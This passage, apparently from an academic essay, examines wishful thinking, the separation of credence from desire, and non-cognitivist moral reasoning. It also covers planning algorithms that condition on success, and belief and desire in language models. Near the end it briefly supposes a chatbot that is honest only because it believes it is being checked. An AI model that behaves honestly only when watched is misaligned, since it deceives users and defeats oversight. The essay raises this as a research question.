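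The drawback of containment is that people have to remember where their conclusions came from. Suppose the manager writes "arrive 3 p.m." on a schedule and a clerk copies it into the hospital's computer. A doctor who reads it there will expect the residents at three. This is reasonable, because hospital schedules are usually good evidence, but the doctor now believes something the manager only assumed for planning.

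A non-cognitivist might try to extend containment to values, so that in any context where Edgar accepts that lying is wrong, he could also accept, without believing it, that the souls of liars will be punished. But he accepts that lying is wrong in every context, so he would have to plan his whole life around the punishment while betting as if it were as likely as not. The builder had a reason to live with such a mismatch, because planning on a high price protected her from ruin. Edgar has no comparable purpose, and he seems to be trying to find out what happens to liars, not to plan for the worst.

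### Separation

In expected utility theory, a person evaluates an act by considering each state the world might be in, multiplying the probability of that state by how good the result would be, and adding up the products. If the act doesn't affect which state the world is in, the formula is

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s).

P(s) is her credence in state s, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in that state, meaning how much she would like the result. Her evidence about the road should determine P, while U depends on what she cares about.

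Suppose loading extra cylinders has a utility of −1, because it takes time, and running out of oxygen on the road has a utility of −100. If the manager's credence in a long drive is 0.1, leaving the cylinders behind has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−100) = −10, so she should load them, even if loading were nine times as much trouble. Now suppose fear of running out raises her credence to 0.5. The expected utility of leaving the cylinders falls to −50, and she would accept almost five times as much trouble as the danger warrants, because she has counted the danger in both the utility and the probability. Separation prevents this mistake. It also prevents the one Jennifer made when she let her stronger desire for promotion change more than her utilities.

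*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) points out that decision theorists often derive a person's probabilities from her preferences. This is compatible with separation. An observer may infer from a woman's preferred bets that she thinks rain is unlikely, but her preference for those bets is not her reason for thinking so. Separation also allows people to treat their own desires as evidence. If Jennifer's firm promoted whoever wanted the job most, she could treat her desire for the job as evidence that she would get it.

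Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, keeps plausibility separate from desirability in a logic that doesn't use numbers. In its main example, two robots or self-driving cars meet at a crossroads, and each wants to avoid both a collision and a delay. Each agent ranks the situations it considers possible by how plausible they are and, independently, by how desirable they are. An agent believes a claim if the claim is true in all the most plausible situations, and strongly desires it if every situation in which it is true is more desirable than every situation in which it is false.

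Lorini then shows how to turn such an agent into a wishful thinker by adding a constraint:

*Either all the most plausible situations are among the most desirable ones, or all the most plausible situations are among the least desirable ones.*

It follows that if an agent strongly desires something and doesn't believe the opposite, it believes that thing. In symbols,

(SD φ ∧ ¬B ¬φ) → B φ,

where SD stands for strong desire and B for belief. Jennifer is a simple case. She considers two situations possible, one in which she gets the promotion and a less desirable one in which she doesn't. Before her circumstances changed she found them equally plausible. The constraint doesn't let her stay undecided, because the most plausible situations would then include both the best and the worst. She has to make up her mind, and unless she believes that she won't get the promotion, she believes that she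 will.

The constraint is stronger than the formula that follows from it. Suppose Jennifer thinks the most plausible outcome is a small pay rise, which she would like less than a promotion but more than being fired. Her most plausible situation is neither the best nor the worst, so she violates the constraint. But she satisfies the formula, since she believes that she won't be promoted and that she won't be fired. The formula is better for modelling wishful thinking alone. Lorini leaves a detailed study of wishful agents for later.

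Lorini and three colleagues later developed a logic that defines desires in terms of beliefs. In *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (de Lima et al., 2024), an agent desires something if it explicitly believes that the thing would bring it a reward. Suppose a woman wants coffee because she believes that if she has coffee, she will feel pleasure. If she also believes that she won't feel any pleasure this morning, she has to conclude that she won't have coffee. That inference is sound only because her desire is a prediction about what coffee will do to her. In Lorini's earlier logic, wanting coffee would imply nothing about whether she gets any.

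Separation doesn't determine whether Edgar could rationally change his attitudes after reading the book. In Lorini's models, any plausibility ranking can be combined with any desirability ranking, so his attitudes before and after are both permissible. To assess the change itself, a non-cognitivist needs a rule about how attitudes may change. Separation is also only a rule about good reasoning, and some planning algorithms deliberately break it by treating goals as probabilities.

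### Insulation

Bugeja finds in Dorr's argument the idea that a change in Edgar's motivations alone could not make it rational for him to change his view of the afterlife. Insulation is a strict version of this idea. In terms of Gibbard's pairs of worlds and plans, a person who changes only her values may rule out plans, but not any world she previously considered possible.

This rule excludes almost all useful mixed conditionals. Suppose the manager has ruled out neither a world in which no second bus is coming nor a plan that forbids leaving anyone behind. If she has ruled out the combination of the two, she will have to rule out that world as soon as she settles on the plan. To avoid this whatever she decides later, she must keep every combination of a world and a plan that are each still open to her. But accepting "if we must not leave anyone behind, a second bus is coming" rules out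 such a combination. She can therefore accept the conditional only if she already rejects its first part or accepts its second, and in either case she can't use it to learn anything about the bus.

Edgar was undecided about both lying and the afterlife, so he is at fault under the insulation rule. Either he should not have accepted what his teachers told him, or he should have stopped accepting it when he came to disapprove of lying.

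Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe credences that have the same feature. They divide each possible world into a non-evaluative state, such as all the physical facts, and an evaluative state, such as all the facts about what is good. The probability of the world is the product of the probabilities of the two states. If Edgar had such credences, with 0.3 that lying is wrong and 0.48 that liars will be punished, his credence in both would be 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.144. His credence in the punishment, supposing that lying is wrong, would then be 0.144 / 0.3 = 0.48, and the book would not change it. Bradley and List use the model to show that a certain theory of desire is consistent, and don't claim that everyone's credences should be like this.

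Insulation does let values depend on facts, since a plan in Gibbard's sense covers every contingency. This gives the right result when Jennifer falls in love with the flat. She can adopt the plan of buying it if she gets the promotion and not otherwise, which rules out no worlds. But she may not settle that buying the flat is right while it remains open whether she will be able to pay for it, because she could then infer that the promotion is coming.

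But the insulation rule also forbids some ordinary reasoning. Suppose a woman has been reliably told that her sister, a vet, never does anything cruel. She reads about an operation on dogs' ears, decides that it is cruel and concludes that her sister doesn't perform it. The rule doesn't let her draw this conclusion from her judgment about cruelty. She would need factual evidence, such as her sister's views on similar operations. Enoch and Lenman might say that she usually has such evidence. A cognitivist has no reason to require it, because he thinks that her judgment is a belief and that she can reason from it as she would from any other. So insulation seems attractive mainly to people who already think that moral judgments are like desires and that Dorr is right about what such attitudes can support.

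### Rechecking

Under a weaker rule, a person who comes to accept the value claim in a mixed conditional should check that her grounds for the conditional still support it before she draws the conclusion. This rule lets the woman reason from what she knows about her sister, but guards against conditionals that stop being credible once their first part is true, like Schroeder's about the moon and the billy goat.

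Suppose the care-home manager is wondering whether they must take the residents' pets. She thinks it is probably all right to leave them for a night with plenty of food. She also has no idea whether the depot has a second bus free. If we treat the claim about the pets as something she can have a credence in, her credences might be these:

| | A second bus is free | No second bus is free | Total |
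|---|---|---|---|
| They must take the pets | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| It is all right to leave the pets | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Let V be the claim that they must take the pets, and C the claim that a second bus is free. Her credence in "not-V or C" is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. On one common reading of "if", the sentence "if they must take the pets, a second bus is free" means only "not-V or C", so she might well accept it.

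Then she sees a resident saying goodbye to his old spaniel, and decides that they must take the pets after all. If she kept the conditional, she could conclude that there is very probably a second bus. But her credence in C, given V, is only 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. That was also her credence in the bus before she saw the spaniel, so she takes the question about the pets to have no bearing on the bus. She had been confident of the conditional only because she was confident that they could leave the pets.

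In general, the credence in "not-V or C" exceeds the credence in C given V by

P(not-V) × P(not-C given V),

which here is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The excess is credibility that the conditional will lose if V turns out to be true. It is small if she already accepts V, or if V strongly supports C. Edgar's conditional passes the test, because his credence in the punishment was 0.9 on the supposition that lying is wrong.

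Many philosophers think a person should accept "if V, C" only to the extent that she would be confident of C, supposing V. By that rule, the manager would have given the conditional a credence of 0.5 from the start and had nothing to recheck. But people rarely keep a record of how they came to accept a conditional, and they can easily mistake confidence that V will never happen for confidence that C would hold if V did.

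Rechecking doesn't catch Jennifer's mistake about the flat. She is certain that buying it would be wrong without the promotion, so on the supposition that buying it is right, she is certain of the promotion. Her conditional belief is sound, but she accepted the value claim before finding out about the promotion, on which the claim depended. Someone who prefers rechecking to insulation therefore also needs to check whether she formed the value judgment without taking for granted the fact she now wants to infer.

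### What could replace the credence in a value

The manager's calculation assumed that one can be more or less confident of V. A cognitivist can easily accept this, but if thinking that they must take the pets is a desire-like attitude, it is unclear what the 0.2 measures.

One might say that it measures how strongly the manager favours taking the pets. Michael Smith objected that the non-cognitivist has to represent both how sure she is and how much she thinks it matters, and a single strength of desire can represent only one of these. The two can vary independently. She might be certain that leaving the pets would be slightly wrong, or she might doubt that it would be wrong at all but think that if it is, it is very wrong.

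Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any non-cognitivism with a chance of solving the Frege-Geach problem, and some related problems about consistent probabilities, has what it needs to answer Smith. The answer is easiest to see in a theory of Schroeder's, where to think an act wrong is to be for blaming people who do it. This state can vary in two ways: how strongly the manager is for blaming could represent how sure she is that the act is wrong, and how much blame she is for could represent how much she thinks it matters.

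*Attitudinal ambivalence* proposes instead that a non-cognitivist can understand moral doubt as having conflicting attitudes towards the same thing. If the manager is drawn four times as strongly towards leaving the pets as towards taking them, we could turn this into shares of 0.8 and 0.2. But these shares would give only the totals in the right-hand column of the table. Rechecking uses the figures in the row for taking the pets, each of which combines an attitude towards pets with an opinion about buses.

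A non-cognitivist could supply them by putting weights that add up to 1 on Gibbard's pairs of worlds and plans. The manager's confidence that there is a second bus, given that they must take the pets, would be the share of the weight on pet-taking plans that falls on worlds with a second bus. The arithmetic would be the same as before. The difficulty is explaining why one distribution of weights is more reasonable than another. When Edgar's teachers told him about liars, he put more weight on pairs in which forbidding lying goes with punishment. A cognitivist can say that the teachers gave him evidence of a connection between two facts, but a non-cognitivist has to describe what they gave him in some other way. *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (2020) still calls degrees of moral certainty a difficult challenge for non-cognitivists.

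The manager also doesn't need a number for V. She could ask what reasons she had for expecting a bus if they must take the pets, other than her view that they could leave the pets behind. She would find none and drop the conditional, whereas Edgar would remember learning his from his teachers. This version is easier to use, and a non-cognitivist can accept it. But it doesn't answer Dorr, who granted that Edgar had good grounds for the conditional and asked how disapproval could be a good second premise.

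### Lewis on desire as belief about the good

Separation would be hard to apply if a desire were just a belief about what is good. In *Desire as belief* (1988), David Lewis argued against a precise version of this idea, on which a rational person desires something to exactly the degree that she believes it would be good. On this view, if her credence that moving the care home to higher ground would be good is 0.5, her desire for the move also has a strength of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

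Lewis gave a simpler argument in 1996, which *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) sets out in detail. The argument also assumes that learning that something is true doesn't change how much one desires it. Together with the theory of desire, this implies that the manager's credence that the move would be good must stay the same if she learns that the home is moving. The two claims must therefore be independent, and remain so whatever else she learns.

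Suppose they start out independent, each with a credence of 0.5, so each of the four combinations has a credence of 0.25. A councillor she trusts then tells her that either the home is moving or it would be good if it did, but won't say which. This rules out one combination and leaves three, with a credence of 1/3 each. Her credence that the move would be good rises to 2/3, but her credence that it would be good given that the home is moving stays at 1/2. If she then learns that the home is moving, her desire for the move has to fall from 2/3 to 1/2, which contradicts the assumption. Lewis concluded that the theory of desire was false.

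Campbell (2017) reports in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that most of Lewis's critics have accepted his argument and tried to show that its consequences are less severe than they appear. Bradley and Stefánsson instead reject the assumption, because it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using, in which a claim's desirability measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day won't be excited to hear that she will. Similarly, nobody would pay to bring about something that she knows has already happened.

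Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simple theory for a different reason. If two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off your boat, you are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, so on the simple theory your desire to save her is close to 1. Saving both is about twice as desirable to you, but your credence that saving both would be good can't be close to 2. The theory must therefore include degrees of goodness as well as degrees of belief. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already suggested that a rational person desires things according to how good she expects them to be. He argued that this view is consistent with decision theory and acceptable to both sides in the dispute over motivation.

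Insulation, the rule Edgar breaks, also protects the simple theory from Lewis's argument. Bradley and List show that if factual and evaluative claims are independent and a person learns only factual ones, she can desire things exactly as much as she believes them good, and learning that those things are true need not change her desires. The councillor's statement amounts to the mixed conditional "if it would not be good for the home to move, it is moving", and someone whose credences obey insulation would not learn such a conditional. A person who allows mixed conditionals and rechecks them can't keep both the simple theory and Lewis's assumption, but as Bradley and List say, it is no surprise that learning a fact changes one's evaluation of it if the two are correlated.

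The result concerns only how strongly a person desires something and how confident she is that it would be good, so it does not show that desires can never support factual beliefs. It also does not decide between cognitivists and non-cognitivists. Bradley and Stefánsson note that "good" in the theory could mean "what would satisfy my desires", which many people who deny objective values could accept.

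Even if the simple theory were true, it would not make people wishful thinkers. Suppose the manager's factual and evaluative credences are independent, and an essay on the value of familiar surroundings lowers her credence that moving would be good from 0.5 to 0.2. Her desire for the move also falls, but her credence that the home will move does not change.

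## Planning algorithms that encode goals as probabilities

Separation keeps a planner's credences apart from her preferences until she has to choose. Some planning algorithms instead put both into a single probability model. In this method, called control as inference, engineers treat success as an event with some probability, suppose it has happened, and calculate which actions probably led to it.

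Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) gives a unified account of control as inference, versions of which are at least ten years older. The method's appeal is largely practical, since it lets engineers plan using the good techniques computer scientists have for calculating probabilities in complicated models. But when the results of actions are uncertain, the simplest version makes the same kind of mistake as a wishful thinker.

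### Success as an event

A planning algorithm needs a model of the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state of the world given the present state and an action. It also needs a reward, a number that measures how good each step is. Levine adds a variable O for each step, which is 1 if the step succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and defines its probability as

P(O = 1 | state, action) = exp(reward),

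where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The rewards have to be zero or negative, since a probability can't exceed 1, but engineers can ensure this by subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them. A reward of 0 makes success certain, a reward of −3 gives it a probability of about 0.05, and a reward of −10 gives it about 0.00005.

Nobody observes O. The engineer stipulates that it is 1 at every step, and the algorithm calculates how probable each course of events is on that condition. The answer is proportional to

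P(course of events) × exp(total reward).

This is a sensible way to plan if each action has only one possible result, because the most probable courses of events are then the ones with the highest total reward. But if an action could turn out in several ways, conditioning on success also changes how probable each result is. By Bayes' theorem,

P(result | action, O = 1) = P(result | action) × P(O = 1 | result) / P(O = 1 | action).

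A result becomes more probable if success is more likely after it than on average after the action, and less probable if success is less likely. The forecast therefore shifts towards good results, although the algorithm has received no new information about the world.

Suppose a delivery company's software has to choose between two routes and counts each hour of delay as a reward of −1. The hill road always costs three hours. The ford costs nothing if the river is low, but if the river is high the van gets stuck for ten hours. The probability of low water is 0.1, so the ford has an expected reward of −9. If the routes are equally probable to begin with, conditioning on success depends only on how likely each is to succeed:

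P(O = 1 | hill road) = exp(−3) ≈ 0.050

P(O = 1 | ford) = 0.1 × exp(0) + 0.9 × exp(−10) ≈ 0.100

Conditioning therefore favours the ford by about 2 to 1, even though the ford is a much worse choice. Given that the van takes the ford and succeeds, the probability of low water is 0.1/0.10004, or over 0.999.

The same thing happens in longer plans. The algorithm works backward from the last step and gives each action a value. If the next state is certain, an action's value is its reward plus the value of that state. If the next state is uncertain, exact conditioning doesn't add the average value of the possible states. It adds

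log (average of exp(value)),

and one very good state can dominate this average even if it is unlikely. On this scale the ford is worth −2.3, not −9. Levine says that the calculation in effect lets the agent control the dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics.

Even the choice of units affects which route conditioning favours. If the company counted delays in half-hours, every reward would double and conditioning would favour the ford by about 40 to 1. If it counted them in units of five hours, conditioning would favour the hill road by about 2.5 to 1.

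None of these probabilities is wrong in itself. If a driver picked her route by tossing a coin and an honest witness reported that O was 1, we should guess that she took the ford and found the river low. But unlike the company's hope for a quick delivery, the witness's report would be evidence about the river.

The software would still send the van into the river even if it merely accepted that the delivery will succeed, as the builder accepted that her house would cost 110 thousand. Containment would stop it from telling a customer that the river is low, but would not prevent a mistake made inside the plan. The builder could safely plan on her assumption because she had chosen the highest price she thought possible, whereas the software plans on the best result.

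### Holding the dynamics fixed

The standard repair lets the algorithm change only its policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The probabilities of the results stay as they were in the original model. Levine shows that the policy that best matches the conditioned distribution under this restriction maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. In the van's case, the probability of each route is proportional to exp(expected reward), so

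P(hill road) = exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−9)) ≈ 0.9975.

| | Hill road | Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −3 | −9 |
| Value after exact conditioning on success | −3 | −2.3 |
| Probability of the route after exact conditioning | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Probability of the route with the dynamics fixed | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |

The software still takes the ford about once in 400 deliveries because the entropy term rewards some variety, not because the software overestimates the chance of low water.

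Other papers describe the problem and the repair similarly. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) explains that exact inference treats the next state as if it would "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) describes the repaired agent as believing it can affect the dynamics only through its actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference.

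Wishful thinking can return if engineers don't hold the dynamics fixed. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds that a common type of approximation then tilts the dynamics towards valuable states again. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes another repair, which adds an entropy correction to the objective so that the inference maximises expected reward.

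*Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) agrees that control as inference is inherently risk-seeking, but discusses optimism as an aid to exploration. By sending an empty van to try the ford, the company may learn that the river is low more often than it thought. That is a reason to value the information a trip could provide, which the company can do without raising its estimate of low water to 0.999.

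The same work points out that reversing the sign of one parameter makes the controller risk-averse. The van's software would then treat high water as almost certain, which would lower the value of the ford to about −9.9. It would choose the right route, but its forecast would be too pessimistic.

### Imitating success that was partly luck

A related mistake occurs in systems that learn from records of past behaviour. Engineers train a model to predict which action someone took, given her state and her return, which is the total reward she ended up with. They then specify a high return and carry out the action the model predicts. The best-known system of this kind is the Decision Transformer, from 2021. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the user sets a target return, and after each action the system reduces the target by the reward it received and predicts again. The system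 may imitate mediocre behaviour if the target is too low, and it has few or no comparable records to learn from if the target is too high.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that even a return that appears often in the records can be a bad target. In their simplest example, one action always pays 1 and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. The records come from a player who chooses at random. Of the rounds that paid 1, two-thirds come from the sure action and one-third from a gamble that loses 2.5 on average. A model that imitates these rounds gets

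2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

per round on average, when it could have had 1. More data wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

Paster and colleagues also tested a Decision Transformer on two harder games. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to defend the rightmost column a fifth of the time. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the player scored 1 for making a tile worth 128. They compared it with Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of each action, and with their own method, ESPER. These are the best average scores, where the highest possible score is 1:

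| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is doubtful, because the accompanying text gives its average return as no more than 0.2. The Decision Transformer did worse than ESPER on either figure. It did no better in the game 2048 with all five million steps of data than with 5 per cent of them. Earlier tests mostly did not reveal the problem because their tasks involved little or no chance.

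Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained in this way can reliably achieve a goal if and only if conditioning on the goal doesn't change the dynamics. Levine's repair imposes this condition on the calculation, whereas ESPER searches for goals that already satisfy it. It sorts the records into groups so that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict how chance events turned out. In the gambling example, each group might contain all the rounds in which the player took the same action. ESPER then labels each record with its group's average return, so a win and a loss on the same gamble get the same label. The method needs a reasonably good model of the dynamics, and its training can be unstable.

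Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, attributes the fault to how people define success. Russo proves that if every return lies between 0 and 1, and each record counts as a success with a probability equal to its return, exactly imitating the successes never makes a policy worse, but may barely improve it. For example, if a player has chosen at random between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, imitating the wins raises the chance of winning only from 0.5 to 0.50005.

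Imitating successes can do harm when the definition of success doesn't match what people want. In another of Russo's examples, 99 options have an average return of 0.5 but vary widely, and one reliably returns close to 0.9. If only returns above a moderately high threshold count as successes, imitation favours the reliable option. If the threshold is too high, imitation favours the volatile options, because their returns occasionally exceed it.

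We can apply this to the van by defining its probability of success as 1 + reward/10 instead of exp(reward). The hill road then succeeds with probability 0.7 and the ford with probability 0.1, so conditioning on success favours the hill road by 7 to 1. Given that the van takes the ford and succeeds, the river is still certain to be low. The forecast is therefore at least as distorted as before, even though the software now favours the better route. This shows that a distorted forecast of this kind doesn't by itself lead to a bad choice, and that Levine's exponential formula is part of the reason the van was sent into the river.

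If the company starts again from odds of 7 to 1 and conditions on success a second time, the odds become 49 to 1. Russo leaves open how repeated conditioning behaves in general, and *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies that question.

Developers often train language models on the models' own answers that turned out to be correct. Russo points out that luck in the outcome of an action plays no part here, because when a model adds a word to a text, the result is certain. But when a model has to wait for a customer's reply, a good reply may be due to luck.

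### Taking one's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows that a model trained to predict an expert's behaviour can treat its own actions as evidence about the world, like a sergeant who concludes from his own order that a bridge is mined. In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on her choices will correctly predict a prize in whichever box she opens.

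Suppose the model has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it will predict with certainty that the prize is in box 1, just as it would have for box 2 if it had picked that one. The correct probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. They avoid it by treating the model's own action as an intervention, which means the calculation leaves out how likely the expert would have been to choose that action.

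They also tried both methods on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert pulled the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. They ran each method three times, with twenty rounds per run. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it pulled the best arm in 14 of the 15 final rounds, counting the last five of each run.

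Three runs don't prove much, but a short calculation shows why the model gets stuck. It starts by giving each arm a 0.2 probability of being the best. If it pulls arm 3 at random and treats the pull as the expert's choice, the probability for arm 3 rises to 0.6. If the arm then gives no reward, the probability falls only to 1/3, which is still higher than before the pull. If the model instead treats the pull as an intervention, the same failure lowers the probability from 0.2 to about 0.08.

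The model would predict a frog with the same certainty if the expert had always opened the box with the frog, so its prediction of a prize isn't wishful thinking.

Ortega and colleagues extend the diagnosis to planning from a goal. The planner also chooses its goal, so conditioning on the goal as if it were an observation can give false information about the world. The problem can also arise in conversation, because a language model predicts its next words partly from words it has already written. It might guess that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers and then treat the guess as information from someone who had seen the menu. This does little harm if the customer provides enough information. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that prevents the mistake, but it needs an expert who can show what she would have done at each step. They left open how to prevent the mistake with recordings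 alone.

Treating actions as interventions doesn't prevent every delusion. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes agents who do this but are unsure what causes what. Such an agent can remain deluded forever if the results of her actions always fit her mistaken beliefs. For example, a man who thinks a charm protects him from sharks, and wears it whenever he swims, may never find out that it does nothing.

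### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference began in computational neuroscience as a theory of how the brain works. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a version in which the agent's model includes a probability distribution over future observations that encodes the agent's preferences. The algorithm infers which actions fit these preferences and needs no separate reward function. For example, a heating controller might assign a probability of 0.99 to a room temperature of 20 degrees this evening because the people in the house want it warm.

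Encoding the goal of a warm room as a high probability seems to build wishful thinking into the controller, since wanting a warm room seems to amount to expecting one. A defender can reply that the controller also has an ordinary forecast and uses the preferred distribution only to evaluate it. Suppose the preferred distribution gives a warm room a probability of 0.99, while the forecast gives it 0.9 with the heater on and 0.2 with it off. If the controller scores each action by the average natural logarithm of the preferred probabilities, weighted by the forecast, switching the heater on scores about −0.47 and leaving it off about −3.69. The controller therefore switches the heater on, but it still forecasts that the room will probably be cold if the heater stays off. The logarithms serve as rewards, and calling the preferred distribution a "prior" doesn't change the forecast.

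The reply succeeds only if the algorithm keeps the two distributions apart. If it conditions the forecast on the preferences as Levine's exact method does, the probability of a warm room with the heater off becomes

(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.96.

The controller would still choose to switch the heater on. But if the heater broke down and someone asked whether to get out the blankets, this forecast would be badly misleading. Active inference researchers know about this problem. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* warns that conditioning on a goal favours sequences of events in which the goal comes about by chance.

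A defender might also say that the controller's expectation of a warm room makes itself true by leading the controller to heat the room. This argument resembles Velleman's idea of accepting a claim in order to make it true, and it has the same limits as Marušić's defence of the smoker. Even with the heater on, the room stays cold one evening in ten, and the controller can't prevent that.

### Planning backward from a goal

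In the forum post *Backchaining causes wishful thinking*, Goetz suggests that people think wishfully because of how they plan. Someone who plans backward starts from her goal, looks for an action that would achieve it, then for something that would make that action possible, and so on. At each step she needs only one way to proceed and doesn't have to look for everything that might go wrong. This works fairly well for actions, because people usually notice when an action fails and can try again.

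Goetz thinks that people build chains of inference in the same way, treating "believe this" as one more step in a plan. They look for support for a belief that suits them and don't look for evidence against it. But putting a belief into a plan doesn't make it true, and they may never find out that it was false. Long chains make this worse because, as with the ten estimates in the planner's budget, each step may be likely to hold even though the whole chain is not.

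A commenter asked whether someone who planned this way would be as happy to take a pill that made her believe the world was saved as to save it. Goetz replied that she must be able to distinguish causing something from causing herself to believe it, and admitted that the post needed revising to allow for this distinction. The commenter also asked why some desires lead to successful action and others to wishful thinking. Goetz answered that the one-sided search for support works better for actions than for inferences. This answer explains why the method is riskier for beliefs, but not which beliefs people will get wrong.

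There is some evidence that people reason backward. *Why people predict backward or forward* describes research in which people sometimes learned to predict from future goals to the actions that precede them, but this doesn't show that reasoning backward makes them overconfident. *optimistic assumptions longterm planning and cope*, another forum post, recommends working backward in puzzle games because players who start with whatever is easiest to move often waste their time. Such puzzles involve little or no chance, so they don't test what happens when a step in the plan may fail.

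The van is a better test, because both versions of Levine's algorithm work backward from the end of the journey. The exact version overestimates the ford because it gives so much weight to the best result. The repaired version goes through the steps in the same order but recommends the hill road, because it averages over what the river might do. So backward planning need not be wishful if the planner accounts for how likely each step is to fail. Goetz's explanation is more convincing as a criticism of one-sided search, which can also mislead someone who plans forward.

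### How far the algorithms resemble wishful thinkers

Control as inference resembles Jennifer's wishful thinking most closely when it changes the probability of something that no action can affect. The software can't change the river's level, but if it conditions on a successful delivery while both routes are still open, the probability of low water rises from 0.1 to about 0.7. The company's preference for a quick trip has changed a forecast about the river, much as Jennifer's need for money changed her expectations about her firm.

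One difference is that the software's model still contains the original figure of 0.1, so an engineer can use it to answer a customer's question about the river even while the planning calculation uses 0.7. Whether 0.7 resembles a belief depends on what else the system does with it. If it only affects the choice of route, it is more like the builder's figure of 110 thousand, though much less prudent. Jennifer, by contrast, expects to be promoted and would presumably say so if asked.

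The Decision Transformer resembles Jennifer even less, since the basic version only has to predict actions. It gambles because some of the players it imitates gambled and won, and it doesn't have to predict how its own gamble will turn out. Jennifer, by contrast, expects a promotion even if she can do nothing to bring it about.

The algorithms are also easier to correct. An engineer can keep the probability of low water at 0.1 regardless of which water level the company wants. Jennifer could try to do the same by writing down her estimate before she thinks about the money, but she would still have to trust the note after she came to expect the promotion.

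## Value commitments in language models

An engineer can look up the probability of low water in one part of the delivery company's software and the rewards in another, but a language model has no such separate parts. Developers first train it to predict text and then to give the kinds of answers they want, and both stages adjust the same numbers, called weights. Suppose the resulting chatbot tells users the truth even when a lie would please them more, and says, when asked, that it should not deceive them. It isn't obvious what kind of state the training has produced.

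The chatbot might believe that deceiving users is wrong, or it might have a desire-like attitude that steers it away from deceiving them. It might use "I should not deceive users" as a premise only while working as an assistant, which would be practical acceptance. Or it might be playing the role of an honest assistant, as it could play a pirate. In ordinary situations, all four would lead to the same truthful answer.

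Practical acceptance is voluntary, and in that respect it doesn't fit a chatbot's commitment to honesty well, because the developers chose that value and the chatbot acquired it through training it didn't choose. An instruction in a prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers, is more like a premise that someone adopts for a purpose.

### Beliefs and desires in language agents

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that on most theories of belief and desire, some existing AI systems can have both. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a language model with files that store observations, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent starts with a short biography and uses ordinary sentences to record what happens around it. A program selects the important ones, and the language model uses them to write a plan for the day.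 One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

On Stalnaker's theory, beliefs and desires are connected dispositions to act. Interpretationists such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett say that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour. The party planner is a good candidate for having beliefs and desires on both theories, because its many conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that its beliefs are sentences in its memory, and its desires are sentences in its memory about what it desires.

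Some versions of interpretationism would attribute beliefs to a thermometer. Dennett avoids this by requiring that the beliefs explain the system better than its physics or design would. Eric Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief, so on his view an unconscious agent could be at most a borderline believer. Representationalists look for something inside the system that represents the claim. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief has universal support, and that attributing beliefs to AI systems may make them seem more human than they are.

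Stalnaker's theory connects belief and desire, which makes it difficult to identify values from behavior. A chatbot's honest answers might come from an aversion to deceiving people, or from a belief that someone is checking and an aversion to being caught. To tell these apart, we would have to see what the chatbot does when it has good evidence that nobody is checking.

The question is harder for a chatbot trained to be honest than for an agent in Smallville. Someone could delete the sentence about the party and leave the rest of the agent's memory alone, but training a chatbot to be honest produces no such sentence. Even in Smallville, plans and observations are not fully separate, because the program stores both in the same memory. An agent that retrieves "the party is at five" may need to know whether this was a plan or something it read on a poster. The doctor who found the care-home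 manager's arrival time on the hospital computer had the same problem.

### Acting as though certain

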